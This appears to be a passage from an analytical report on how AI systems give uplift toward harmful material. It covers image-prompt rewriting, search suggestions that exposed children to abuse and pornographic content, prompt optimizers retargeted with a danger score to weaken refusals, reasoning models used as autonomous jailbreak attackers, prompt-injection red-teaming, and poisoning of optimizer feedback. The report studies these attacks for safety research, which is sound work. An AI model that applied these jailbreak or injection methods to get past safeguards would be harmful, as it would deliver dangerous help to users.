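Rewriting also remains an imperfect way to remove harmful content. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a rewriter of harmful image prompts. Rewriting worked well on direct requests for harmful pictures, but much less well when the prompt asked for the same content as text in the picture.

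OpenAI has published test figures for such a cleanup working alongside filters in ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. The product has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before drawing. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the company trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. OpenAI tested both modes on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and used a model to judge the results.

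| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules, before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those images that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images that broke the rules and got past the filters | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode made less than a third as many forbidden pictures as instant mode, but the final failure rates were almost the same. If the filters had caught 96.1% of thinking mode's forbidden pictures, as they did in instant mode, its final failure rate would have been only about 0.26%. Thinking mode probably cleaned up the most obvious requests, which the filters would mostly have caught anyway, and left the subtler ones. The check on the prompt text caught 77.2% of the forbidden pictures in instant mode and only 47.8% in thinking mode, which fits this explanation. So a large drop in forbidden pictures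 at the rewriting stage doesn't guarantee a similar drop in the number that reach users. The two modes differ in more than rewriting, so the comparison can't give a precise figure for the effect of the cleanup.

By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its image safeguards without mentioning rewriting. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists checks that refuse a request before it reaches the image model, and a monitoring model that examines the inputs and the finished picture. With the model built for precise editing, 77.0% of deliberately difficult prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that was not blocked.

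The balance depended heavily on the subject. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, and 10.4% led to a safe picture. For political prompts, the safeguards blocked 9.2%, and 90.4% led to a safe picture. Some of the safe pictures may have come from rewritten requests, but the figures don't separate these from cases where the image model simply drew something harmless.

The detail a system adds could matter more when more knowledge is built into the system. In 2023, OpenAI's red teamers asked DALL·E 3 for diagrams related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and found little risk, partly because the pictures were scientifically inaccurate. In 2026, a bioweapons expert reviewed pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and judged that a limited number were accurate enough that they could help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI didn't report whether thinking mode, which can search the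 web, produced more of these pictures than instant mode. In both modes, it applied a special biological safety policy to all of the image model's inputs and outputs.

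## Search suggestions and query expansion that led users to harmful material

A search engine can change a query without showing the user, much as DALL·E 3 changed image prompts, or it can suggest a new query that the user can choose to run. The best-documented problems involve visible suggestions. The hidden methods are older, and it is easier to see where their added words come from.

### Moving a query toward relevant documents

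The classic method is the Rocchio algorithm, which grew out of SMART, a document search system from the early 1960s. It represents the query and each document as a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. The user runs a search and marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant. The algorithm then computes a new query:

q_new = α × q + β × (average of the relevant documents) − γ × (average of the irrelevant documents)

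Here q is the original query, and the system's designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. A large α keeps the search close to what the user typed, while a large β moves it toward the documents the user liked.

Suppose someone types "tomato balcony", marks two pages about growing tomatoes in pots as relevant, and marks a soup recipe as irrelevant. With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, the numbers work out like this:

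| | tomato | balcony | pot | soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First relevant page | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second relevant page | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant page | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| New query | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | −1 |

Systems usually replace a negative weight with zero. Suppose the engine then scores each page by multiplying its word counts by the query's weights and adding up the results. A gardening guide with one mention of tomatoes, four of pots and none of balconies would go from 1 point to 8. Another soup recipe, with three mentions of tomatoes, would go from 3 to 6. The guide would overtake the recipe because it mentions pots, a word the user never typed.

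Some systems don't ask users to mark relevant results and instead assume that the top few are relevant. The formula doesn't measure harm in either case. If the top results for a vague query are harmful, the automatic version can add their vocabulary to any user's next search, whereas the version with marking adds it only if the user marks those results as relevant.

### Searching with an invented answer

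The Rocchio method starts from an initial set of search results. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), which starts instead from a passage that a language model writes as a possible answer to the question. A neural network called an encoder turns this passage into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and the system returns the real documents whose numbers are closest to those of the passage.

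The model can also write several passages, as *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) explains in its account of HyDE. If d₁ to d_N are the invented passages and f is the encoder, the system searches with their average:

v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / N

For the tomato question, an invented passage might mention drainage holes and dwarf varieties but recommend the wrong size of pot. The mistake would probably do little harm, because the user never reads the passage and the encoder tends to filter out incorrect details. Gao and colleagues found that HyDE did much better than the same kind of encoder without the invented passages, and about as well as systems trained specifically for search.

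This tolerance for mistakes could help attackers. A wrong step can ruin a chatbot's harmful answer, but a HyDE passage containing the same mistake might still lead the search to a real document that gets the step right. But a model with safety training might refuse to write the passage, and the system would then have to search with the text of the refusal or the user's original query.

*Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* proposes returning to relevance feedback, with a language model judging relevance. A model in that role doesn't have to write anything harmful, so it may be less likely to refuse.

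### One question, many searches

In its guide for website owners, Google illustrates query fan-out with someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. A person who had never considered herbicides would get pages about them, as well as pages about chemical-free methods. The extra searches can make a request more specific or direct it toward safer options.

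Google's May 2025 announcement, *AI in Search*, described a Deep Search feature that could run hundreds of searches. In April 2026 Nick Fox, who heads Google's search, maps and advertising products, said that AI Mode breaks a request into "tens, maybe hundreds, maybe even thousands" of sub-queries, according to PPC Land (2026).

ChatGPT can also search in rounds. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for CCR8 drug development and then, after reading the results, for CHS-114, a drug candidate the researcher hadn't mentioned. This is close to Rocchio's method, because the first results supply words for the second search, but the user doesn't mark which results are relevant. Research agents also write their own sub-queries during longer tasks.

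ChatGPT may also use saved memories when it rewrites a query, so two people who type the same question can trigger different searches. A test with a new account therefore won't show everything a long-standing user might get.

### Bing's suggestions

Visible suggestions mostly come from other people's searches. Without good filters, a few people's searches for harmful material can become suggestions for everyone else.

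Engadget (October 2018) reported that Bing showed bigoted suggestions for a video search on a former first lady, and that image searches led to suggested queries about underage girls. Microsoft removed the offensive terms and said it was continuing to improve its systems.

About three months later, the technology news site TechCrunch published a more serious investigation. After an anonymous tipster claimed that illegal images of children were easy to find on Bing, TechCrunch asked AntiToxin, an online safety startup, to check. AntiToxin ran its tests from December 30, 2018, to January 7, 2019, with SafeSearch, Bing's adult-content filter, switched off, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft Bing search surfaces and suggests images of child sexual abuse* (2019).

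The researchers reported that Bing searches for child sexual abuse material returned such images. Bing also suggested search terms, in the search bar and among the results, that led to more of these images. Some of the suggestions appeared after seemingly innocent searches, according to *The Internet Investigation Report* from IICSA, the UK's public inquiry into child sexual abuse.

GeekWire's account doesn't give the number of searches. AntiToxin was trying to find out whether the problem existed, so its results can't show how often an ordinary user would have encountered it. TechCrunch, as quoted by Gizmodo, made a rough comparison with Google, where similar searches produced less worrying material and nothing as clearly illegal. That suggests Microsoft could have done better with the technology of the time.

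Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, called the results "clearly" unacceptable and said the company had acted immediately to remove them. Microsoft also removed related suggestions and changed its tools for reporting images and videos, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Suggests Child Porn, Study Finds*. AntiToxin said it could still find abuse material after the cleanup (The Star, *Child pornography easily found on Microsoft Bing*, 2019).

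Microsoft later gave the inquiry a different account of the images, saying its own investigation had suggested that they were sexually explicit pictures of people over 18 and therefore not illegal. It had nevertheless changed Bing so that searches related to child abuse no longer returned adult content. Microsoft accepted that common search terms shouldn't lead to "suboptimal results". One of its witnesses told the inquiry that the article had made the company rethink how it directed engineering work on the problem.

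The disagreement over the images affects how serious the failure was, but it matters less for the suggestions, because an innocent search shouldn't have led to explicit pictures of people of any age. IICSA concluded that bad publicity seemed to drive changes at internet companies as much as any concerted commitment to protect children. The Bing case fits that conclusion, since Microsoft had dealt with one set of bad suggestions a few months earlier but relied on a journalist to find the next set.

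### TikTok's suggestions to children's accounts

Global Witness, a campaign group, came across sexual search suggestions on TikTok in April 2025 while researching something else. It reported them to TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. In late July and early August the group repeated the test with four new accounts, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*.

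The researchers registered each account as a 13-year-old's and turned on Restricted Mode, which is supposed to hide sexually suggestive content. They typed no searches of their own. TikTok still recommended sexual search terms under the heading "you may like", and these led to videos ranging from women exposing their breasts to explicit pornography. Uploaders had hidden the pornography inside innocent-looking content to get past TikTok's moderation.

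Nicolaci da Costa reported for CNN, in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*, that Global Witness had used seven accounts on factory-reset phones with no search history. On three accounts, sexualized suggestions appeared the first time the researcher clicked on the search bar. All seven led to pornography within a few clicks.

Seven accounts are too few to estimate a rate reliably. If they were a random sample, three out of seven would be consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 82%. But the design is good for finding the cause. The phones had no history and the researchers had typed nothing, so the request x in the uplift formula was empty and the suggestions can't have reflected an interest the user had shown.

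TikTok responded that it had removed videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. It also said that it had more than 50 safety features for teenagers and removed nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone watched them. The last figure doesn't show how often TikTok suggests a harmful search. TikTok had also promised action after the April finding, but the second round of tests found the same kind of problem.

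The second round took place after new child-protection duties under the UK's Online Safety Act came into force on July 25, 2025. A media lawyer quoted in the Global Witness report called the findings a "clear breach" of the act. A year later Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, began a formal inquiry, which it announced in *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

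The Star's *UK regulator to probe TikTok on child safety measures* (2026) reports that TikTok denied any breach and said its methods for working out users' ages were in line with those of its major competitors. Ofcom had reached no conclusion when it opened the case. Its notice focuses on age checks and harmful content in general and doesn't mention search suggestions, so the case may not settle whether the suggestions broke the law.

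### Looking for it or not

Both incidents involved harmful suggestions, but the people receiving them could have had very different intentions. For one person, the extra chance of reaching harmful material because of a suggestion is roughly

s × c × (h₁ − h₀)

where s is the chance that the suggestion appears, c is the chance that the person selects it, h₁ is the chance that it leads to harmful material, and h₀ is the chance that the person would have found such material anyway.

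For someone who isn't looking for harmful material, h₀ is close to zero, so nearly all the exposure comes from the suggestion. The children's accounts on TikTok are the clearest case. This kind of exposure is a product defect rather than uplift for attackers.

For someone already looking for harmful material, c is high but h₀ may be high too. Children who want pornography, for example, can often find it through ordinary results. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) reports that 62% of the children in its study who visited pornography services had, at least once, come straight from a search engine. It also reports that sites without age checks or similar protections made up 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing. A suggestion adds little when the first page already has what the person wants, but more when it reveals a term they didn't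 know, as Bing's suggestions may have done for people seeking abuse images.

People who aren't looking for harmful material can have more total exposure to it because there are more of them, even if each person's risk is tiny. Suppose 1% of a million such people see a bad suggestion, 2% of those select it, and half of those reach harmful material, for a total of 100 people. Suppose also that 1,000 people are looking for it, half of them see the suggestion, and 80% of those select it. If the suggestion raises their chance of success from 80% to 90%, it accounts for 40 more successes. These numbers are invented, and the two totals measure different harms, so comparing them can't show which group a company should worry about more.

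Some people who search for harmful material also need protection from it. In May 2026, researchers tested four TikTok accounts registered to 13-year-olds, with Restricted Mode on, by searching for hashtags about weight loss, depression, eating disorders and self-harm. People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children from suicide, self harm* (2026) reports that one of the two accounts used to search for self-harm terms then received a suggested search that encouraged self-harm.

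A child making those searches is looking for harmful material but is also its likely victim, so helping them find it is the wrong response. This evidence is weaker than the 2025 result because it involves one suggestion on one account that had already searched for closely related terms. It also isn't fully independent confirmation, because Ava Lee, who spoke for Global Witness about the 2025 tests, was by then running People vs Big Tech. TikTok didn't respond to the group's request for comment.

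### The companies' rules

Google's published rules for autocomplete, which predicts the rest of a query as someone types, are mainly meant to protect people who aren't looking for harmful material. According to 9to5Google, the feature is meant to help people finish a search they already intended, not to suggest new kinds of search. Its guiding principle is that predictions shouldn't shock users. A system that follows these rules closely should rarely introduce anyone to a harmful subject. TikTok's "you may like" suggestions are different because they appear before the user has typed anything.

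Google tries to block search predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful or dangerous. It also tries to block predictions that lead to such content, because an innocent-sounding phrase can bring up harmful results. If the automated filters miss a prediction, staff can remove it along with close variations.

According to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, people may have good reasons to research harmful subjects, and Bing concentrates on protecting them from offensive content they didn't expect. For some subjects, Bing adds warnings or public service announcements.

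Removing a search suggestion protects people who would never have typed the query themselves, but anyone who already knows the words can still enter them. To give those people less help, a search engine also has to change its results, so Microsoft's decision to keep adult content out of searches related to child abuse probably mattered more than deleting particular suggestions.

Hidden query expansion is harder for outsiders to police than visible suggestions. Users can report an offensive suggestion because they can see it, but they may never see the queries a fan-out system runs for them. Google's guide to fan-out doesn't describe any safety check on those queries. Google may well have one, but it had little reason to mention it in a guide for website owners.

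### Does expansion by language models find more harmful documents?

It is unclear whether query expansion by language models makes harmful documents easier to find. The Bing and TikTok tests examined only suggestions that users could see. Gao and colleagues tested whether HyDE finds relevant documents, but didn't measure harm. Google and OpenAI explain how their products expand questions but give no figures for the harmful pages this brings in. A model might make harmful documents easier to find by adding the technical term that a beginner lacks, or harder to find by turning a question about a dangerous act into searches about preventing it.

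Settling this would require running the same questions on the same search index with query rewriting on and off, and having experts grade the pages blind. If H(x) is the number of harmful pages among the first 20 results for a question x, and R(x) is the rewritten question, the effect is the average of H(R(x)) − H(x). The limit of 20 pages should also apply to the combined results when the system splits a question into many searches, because a hundred searches will collect more pages of every kind, including harmful ones, even if the queries are no better than the user's own.

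## Prompt optimizers and reasoning models used to write attacks

Unlike a search system that expands a question, a prompt optimizer discards the attempts that score badly.

### The ordinary loop

The developer gives a prompt optimizer a starting prompt, some tasks and a way of scoring answers. In each round, the optimizer proposes a new prompt, runs the model with it on some of the tasks and uses the scores to revise the prompt, leaving the model unchanged. When its budget runs out, it returns the best prompt it found.

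If s is the prompt, x a task, M the target model and μ a measure of quality, the optimizer is looking for

s* = argmax over s of E[μ(x, M(s, x))]

The prompt s* is the one with the highest average score across the tasks. No optimizer can try every possible prompt, so optimizers differ mainly in how they choose what to try next. DSPy, a software framework anyone can install, includes the well-known optimizers MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA.

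MIPROv2 tunes a prompt's instructions and worked examples together. It first builds several sets of examples from the training data, according to *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026). A language model then drafts many possible instructions based on the developer's program, the data and records of earlier runs. Finally, MIPROv2 tests combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of tasks. Each result updates a statistical model that guides the choice of the next combination to test, according to DSPy's documentation.

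GEPA depends more on written feedback. After a few runs, it gives a language model the current prompt, a record of what happened, the scores and any comments, such as an error message. The model uses these to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. For the garden center's chatbot, a comment that an answer didn't account for pot size might become an instruction to ask about it.

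The prompt optimizer GEPA picks which prompt to build on at random from those that are the best on at least one task, favoring those that are best on many. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), this raised a small model's average score on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimizer always built on the prompt with the best average.

SIMBA runs each task in a small batch several times and finds the tasks whose scores vary most. It then either writes a new rule by comparing good and bad attempts at the same task, or adds a successful attempt to the prompt as an example.

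### Results on harmless tasks

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original MIPRO, which beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues then compared GEPA with MIPROv2 on six benchmarks, which included math, fact checking and following instructions. These are the average scores:

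| | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

Optimization sometimes backfired. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on a set of competition math problems from 27.3% to 20.0%.

DSPy's *Tutorial* on advanced tool use reports that a GPT-4o agent answered 35% of 300 questions correctly with its original prompt, and 60.7% after SIMBA had tuned the prompt on 100 other questions.

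*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) compared GEPA and SIMBA on 186 tasks that involved writing code to set up computer infrastructure. GEPA solved 35 tasks that SIMBA missed, and SIMBA solved 20 that GEPA missed. GEPA's lead of 8 percentage points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). GEPA therefore looks at least as strong as the other two on harmless work.

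### Replacing the quality score with a danger score

The loop works the same way whatever the score rewards. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing the score, so that GEPA searched for instructions that made a model worse at math but still included everything needed to solve the problems. On competition problems that GEPA hadn't used in its search, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with an unfilled answer template instead of a number.

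An outsider who corrupts the feedback can exploit the same indifference without the operator's knowledge. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026), the operators changed the goal themselves. The paper, which appeared at a student research workshop in March 2026, applied all three DSPy optimizers to four models, with this objective:

s* = argmax over s of E[J(x, M(s, x))]

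Here x is a harmful request, s is the system prompt and J is a danger score from 0 to 1. Shamsi and colleagues took 75 requests from each of two public test collections, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench. GPT-5.1 was the judge, and was told to score a clear refusal at 0, practically useful help at 0.6 or above, and detailed guidance at 0.9 or above.

| Target model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
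|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

If J is used as the harm score h in the uplift formula, SIMBA's uplift over the starting prompt is the last column minus the first. This is about 0.70 for Qwen3-8B, 0.41 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratios would give a different impression. Claude's score rose more than sevenfold but was still the lowest of the four, while Gemini's rose by only a fifth because it started high. The starting prompt for every model included an instruction to always answer, which may have raised some of the baselines.

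These averages combine the chance of an answer (p) with its usefulness (q). Claude's 0.347 could mean borderline answers to nearly all of the requests, or full help with about a third of them and refusals for the rest, which an attacker would much prefer.

SIMBA did best on every model, although it ran for at most four rounds with batches of 16 requests. It may have done well because it uses contrasts between runs, such as when a model refuses a request on one run and helps on another, but the study didn't test this. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA second, but MIPROv2 did better than GEPA on Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick in their own figures. They also ran GEPA on a light setting and MIPROv2 on a medium one, so the results don't reliably show which of the two is more dangerous.

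### How far the danger scores can be trusted

The biggest limitation of the result is that the optimizers changed the system prompt, which ordinary chatbot users can't do. Developers who pay for direct access to a model can change it, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. Restrictions on commercial optimizer services wouldn't affect people running open models this way.

Qwen3-8B had the largest rise, but people who can run it can also download models with the safety training already removed. Their alternative, b in the uplift formula, is therefore high, and the optimizer may add very little for them. I would put more weight on the rise of 0.30 for Claude, whose weights can't be downloaded, even though it is less than half as large.

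The second problem is that the judge's scores may be wrong. Shamsi and colleagues checked a random sample of 25 scored answers by hand and found that the scores matched their own judgment. Even if all 25 matched, the judge could be wrong about up to 11% of answers (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Errors at that rate couldn't produce Qwen3-8B's rise, but they could matter for Gemini's. The judge also guided the search, so the final scores may be too high. Because GPT-5.1 scored answers for harm, not correctness, some of the high-scoring answers may not have worked.

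The paper also doesn't describe a separate test set, so the final scores may come from the same requests used to optimize the prompts. DSPy's code for SIMBA chooses the winning prompt by its score on the training examples. With four rounds, it compares at most five prompts at that stage. If individual danger scores have a standard deviation of about 0.4, picking the highest-scoring of five prompts would raise an average over 150 requests by only about 0.04 through luck. That is too little to explain most of the increases, though a prompt tuned to these requests might still do worse on others.

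The study also had no human attackers for comparison. It shows that ordinary optimizers can weaken the refusals of four models when the attacker controls the system prompt, but not how much useful harmful knowledge those models release.

### Results on newer models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a larger test that avoids several of these problems. The test covers Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, three newer Anthropic models. An uncensored open model wrote most of the attacks by rewording 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

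| Attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewordings, guided by the target's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The middle row is closest to a prompt rewriter, because a model rewrites the request once without getting any feedback on the result. Searching with feedback worked much better than a single rewrite against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but only slightly better against Fable 5.1, so it is risky to assume that single-pass rewriters are always the weaker threat.

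The guided methods' successes usually came within one or two rounds of revision, so a limit on very long searches would have prevented few of them.

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models but did worst overall on the two methods that Franco used against all of them. The comparison isn't clean, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 later and with a different attacking model. The results are also success rates with no baseline subtracted.

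The five judges confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes flagged by the search's own scorer, depending on the target and method. The judges also differed from one another, with GPT-6 Astra Pro rating 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. We can't use these figures to correct the scores from GPT-5.1, but they show how much a result can depend on the choice of judge.

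Automated attacks still work on much newer models, but they succeed on only a minority of requests when the attacker can write only the user message and a strict panel checks the answers. Even a 5% success rate matters if an attacker can cheaply try thousands of requests, though someone who needs help with one particular task would fail most of the time.

### Reasoning models as attackers

An optimizer usually tunes one prompt across many requests, whereas a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can adapt its messages during a single conversation. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested four such models as attackers against nine target models. The attackers received instructions at the start and then worked without supervision for ten turns per conversation. The paper reports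 an overall success rate of 97.14%.

The 97.14% figure means that, for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score, 5 out of 5. Each conversation had ten turns, so each request had 360 chances to succeed. The figure doesn't measure how often a typical attacker beat a typical target.

The attackers' separate results varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. The targets varied even more:

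| Target model | Requests that reached the top harm score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

These rates also appear to count a request as a success if the attack worked in any one pairing, since each rate corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 70. They still set a maximum for each pairing, because a pairing can't succeed on more requests than its attacker or its target did overall. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two requests across all four attackers, so no attacker can have succeeded against it on more than 2.86% of requests. No pairing with Qwen3 235B as the attacker can have exceeded 12.86%. Across all 36 pairings, these maximums average less than 50%, and the true average success rate could be much lower.

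Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of top-scoring answers, at 4.28%, or three requests out of 70. The gap between that and 90% suggests large uplift, but the comparison is between one direct message and 40 messages from four attackers. A fairer baseline would let a person without an attacking model keep trying for as long.

Reasoning ability seemed to matter. When the researchers used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, only 4 of 900 answers received the top score. This was a single model, so weaknesses other than its lack of reasoning may explain some of the difference.

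The abstract says that these attacks are accessible to non-experts, which I think goes too far. The researchers refined the instructions they gave the attackers through extensive testing, and the attackers didn't appear to succeed when told only to jailbreak the target. A beginner would need to write good instructions or get them from someone else, and the researchers withheld theirs. The claim would be much more plausible if someone else circulated instructions that worked.

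The attacker models' own safety training also interfered at times. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after succeeding, and Qwen3 235B sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. An uncensored attacker like the one Franco used would presumably have fewer such problems.

The scoring was stronger than in the danger-score study. Three judge models rated every answer, and the three researchers scored 100 of them. The researchers' average ratings agreed closely with the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the researchers could not confirm that the harmful answers were accurate.

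*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbroken answers lose accuracy, by as much as 92% on math problems. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6.

### Developers can run the same search

Developers argue they need automated attacks to find faults before outsiders do. OpenAI has documented this most fully for prompt injection, in which an attacker targets an AI agent's user by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or web page.

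OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that writes prompt injection attacks against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The model could test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reacted and revise the attack. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the attack made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After the model found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and released the updated version to all Atlas users.

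*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a larger system that trains an attacking model and several defending models against each other. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6.

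Unlike the danger-score study, this work compares models with human attackers. In scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did even better. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

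They also found that an attacker that sees the results of its earlier attempts succeeds more often than one making the same number of independent attempts. The earlier table on repeated attempts is based on independent attempts, so it may understate what a person gains from a tool that learns from failure.

GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the competition scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, apart from one case that the researchers judged a grading error. But the human competitors had written their attacks for older models, and GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's style of attack, so a new attacker might do better than either result suggests.

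GPT-5.6 was less resistant to attacks in harder tests. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also left some kinds of task out of training entirely. Across these tests, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

GPT-Red also practiced getting models to answer harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and merely asked for a translation or similar change, because the user would learn nothing new, a rule that fits the idea of uplift well. The main defensive results, however, concern prompt injection. They show that automated attacks can help a developer fix a serious weakness, but they don't show that the same training would undo the rise in danger scores for harmful requests.

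Developers have some advantages over attackers. OpenAI's own attacker could read the Atlas agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and the company could change the agent after each discovery. Open models are harder to fix. Qwen3-8B's developer can release a safer version, but it can't make people delete the copies they already have.

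## When an outsider corrupts a prompt optimizer's feedback

A company that tunes its system prompt on real customers' requests lets strangers supply some of the data its optimizer learns from. If another firm provides the scores, the company also depends on that firm's security. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Microsoft tested what an attacker could achieve through either route. They first released the paper in October 2025 and a slightly expanded version in March 2026.

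The company in this scenario wants a more helpful chatbot. The attacker can influence only the queries or the scores, whereas the operators in the danger-score study by Shamsi and colleagues could change the optimizer itself.

### How TextGrad revises a prompt

TextGrad, the optimizer in most of these experiments, comes from *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust a model to reduce its errors in ordinary machine learning. TextGrad uses written criticism instead.

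The target model answers a query using the current prompt p, and its response r receives an evaluation E. A language model then explains how r should change to get a better evaluation, and how p should change to produce a response like that. Finally, it rewrites p. Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026), in *CPInj*, describe this by analogy with the chain rule in calculus:

∂E/∂p = ∂E/∂r · ∂r/∂p

Both terms on the right are pieces of advice, so nothing is actually multiplied. Suppose the garden center's chatbot tells someone to water tomatoes every day. The advice about r might be that the answer should depend on the weather, and the advice about p might be to have the chatbot ask what the weather is like.

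The language model reads queries, responses and scores together as text, so it can mistake something a customer wrote for a genuine score.

### The experiments

GPT-4.1 both answered the queries and revised the prompt, which began as one sentence calling it a helpful assistant. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, and used 100 for training and 300 for testing. With ten queries per step, the optimizer went through the training requests five times in 50 steps. A classifier and some fixed rules marked each test answer as harmful or not. The main result is the change in attack success rate:

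ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

ASR₀ is the rate with the starting prompt, so ΔASR compares the start with the worst of the 50 steps.

| Queries | Score | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −0.02 |
| Harmful | Correctness | 8% | 27% | +0.18 |
| Harmful | Harm, chosen by the attacker | 7% | 54% | +0.48 |
| Harmful, with false feedback | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | +0.23 |
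| One tenth harmful, with false feedback | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | +0.10 |
| Harmful, with false feedback | Correctness | 8% | 56% | +0.48 |
| Harmful, with false feedback and boundary markers | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% | +0.07 |

Some changes differ by a point from the gap between the other two columns because of rounding.

### Why the choice of score matters

With the helpfulness score, harmful queries alone did not help the attacker. After the first batch, the optimizer rewrote the prompt to put safety first and refuse harmful requests. Even the least safe prompt across the 50 steps was slightly safer than the starting prompt.

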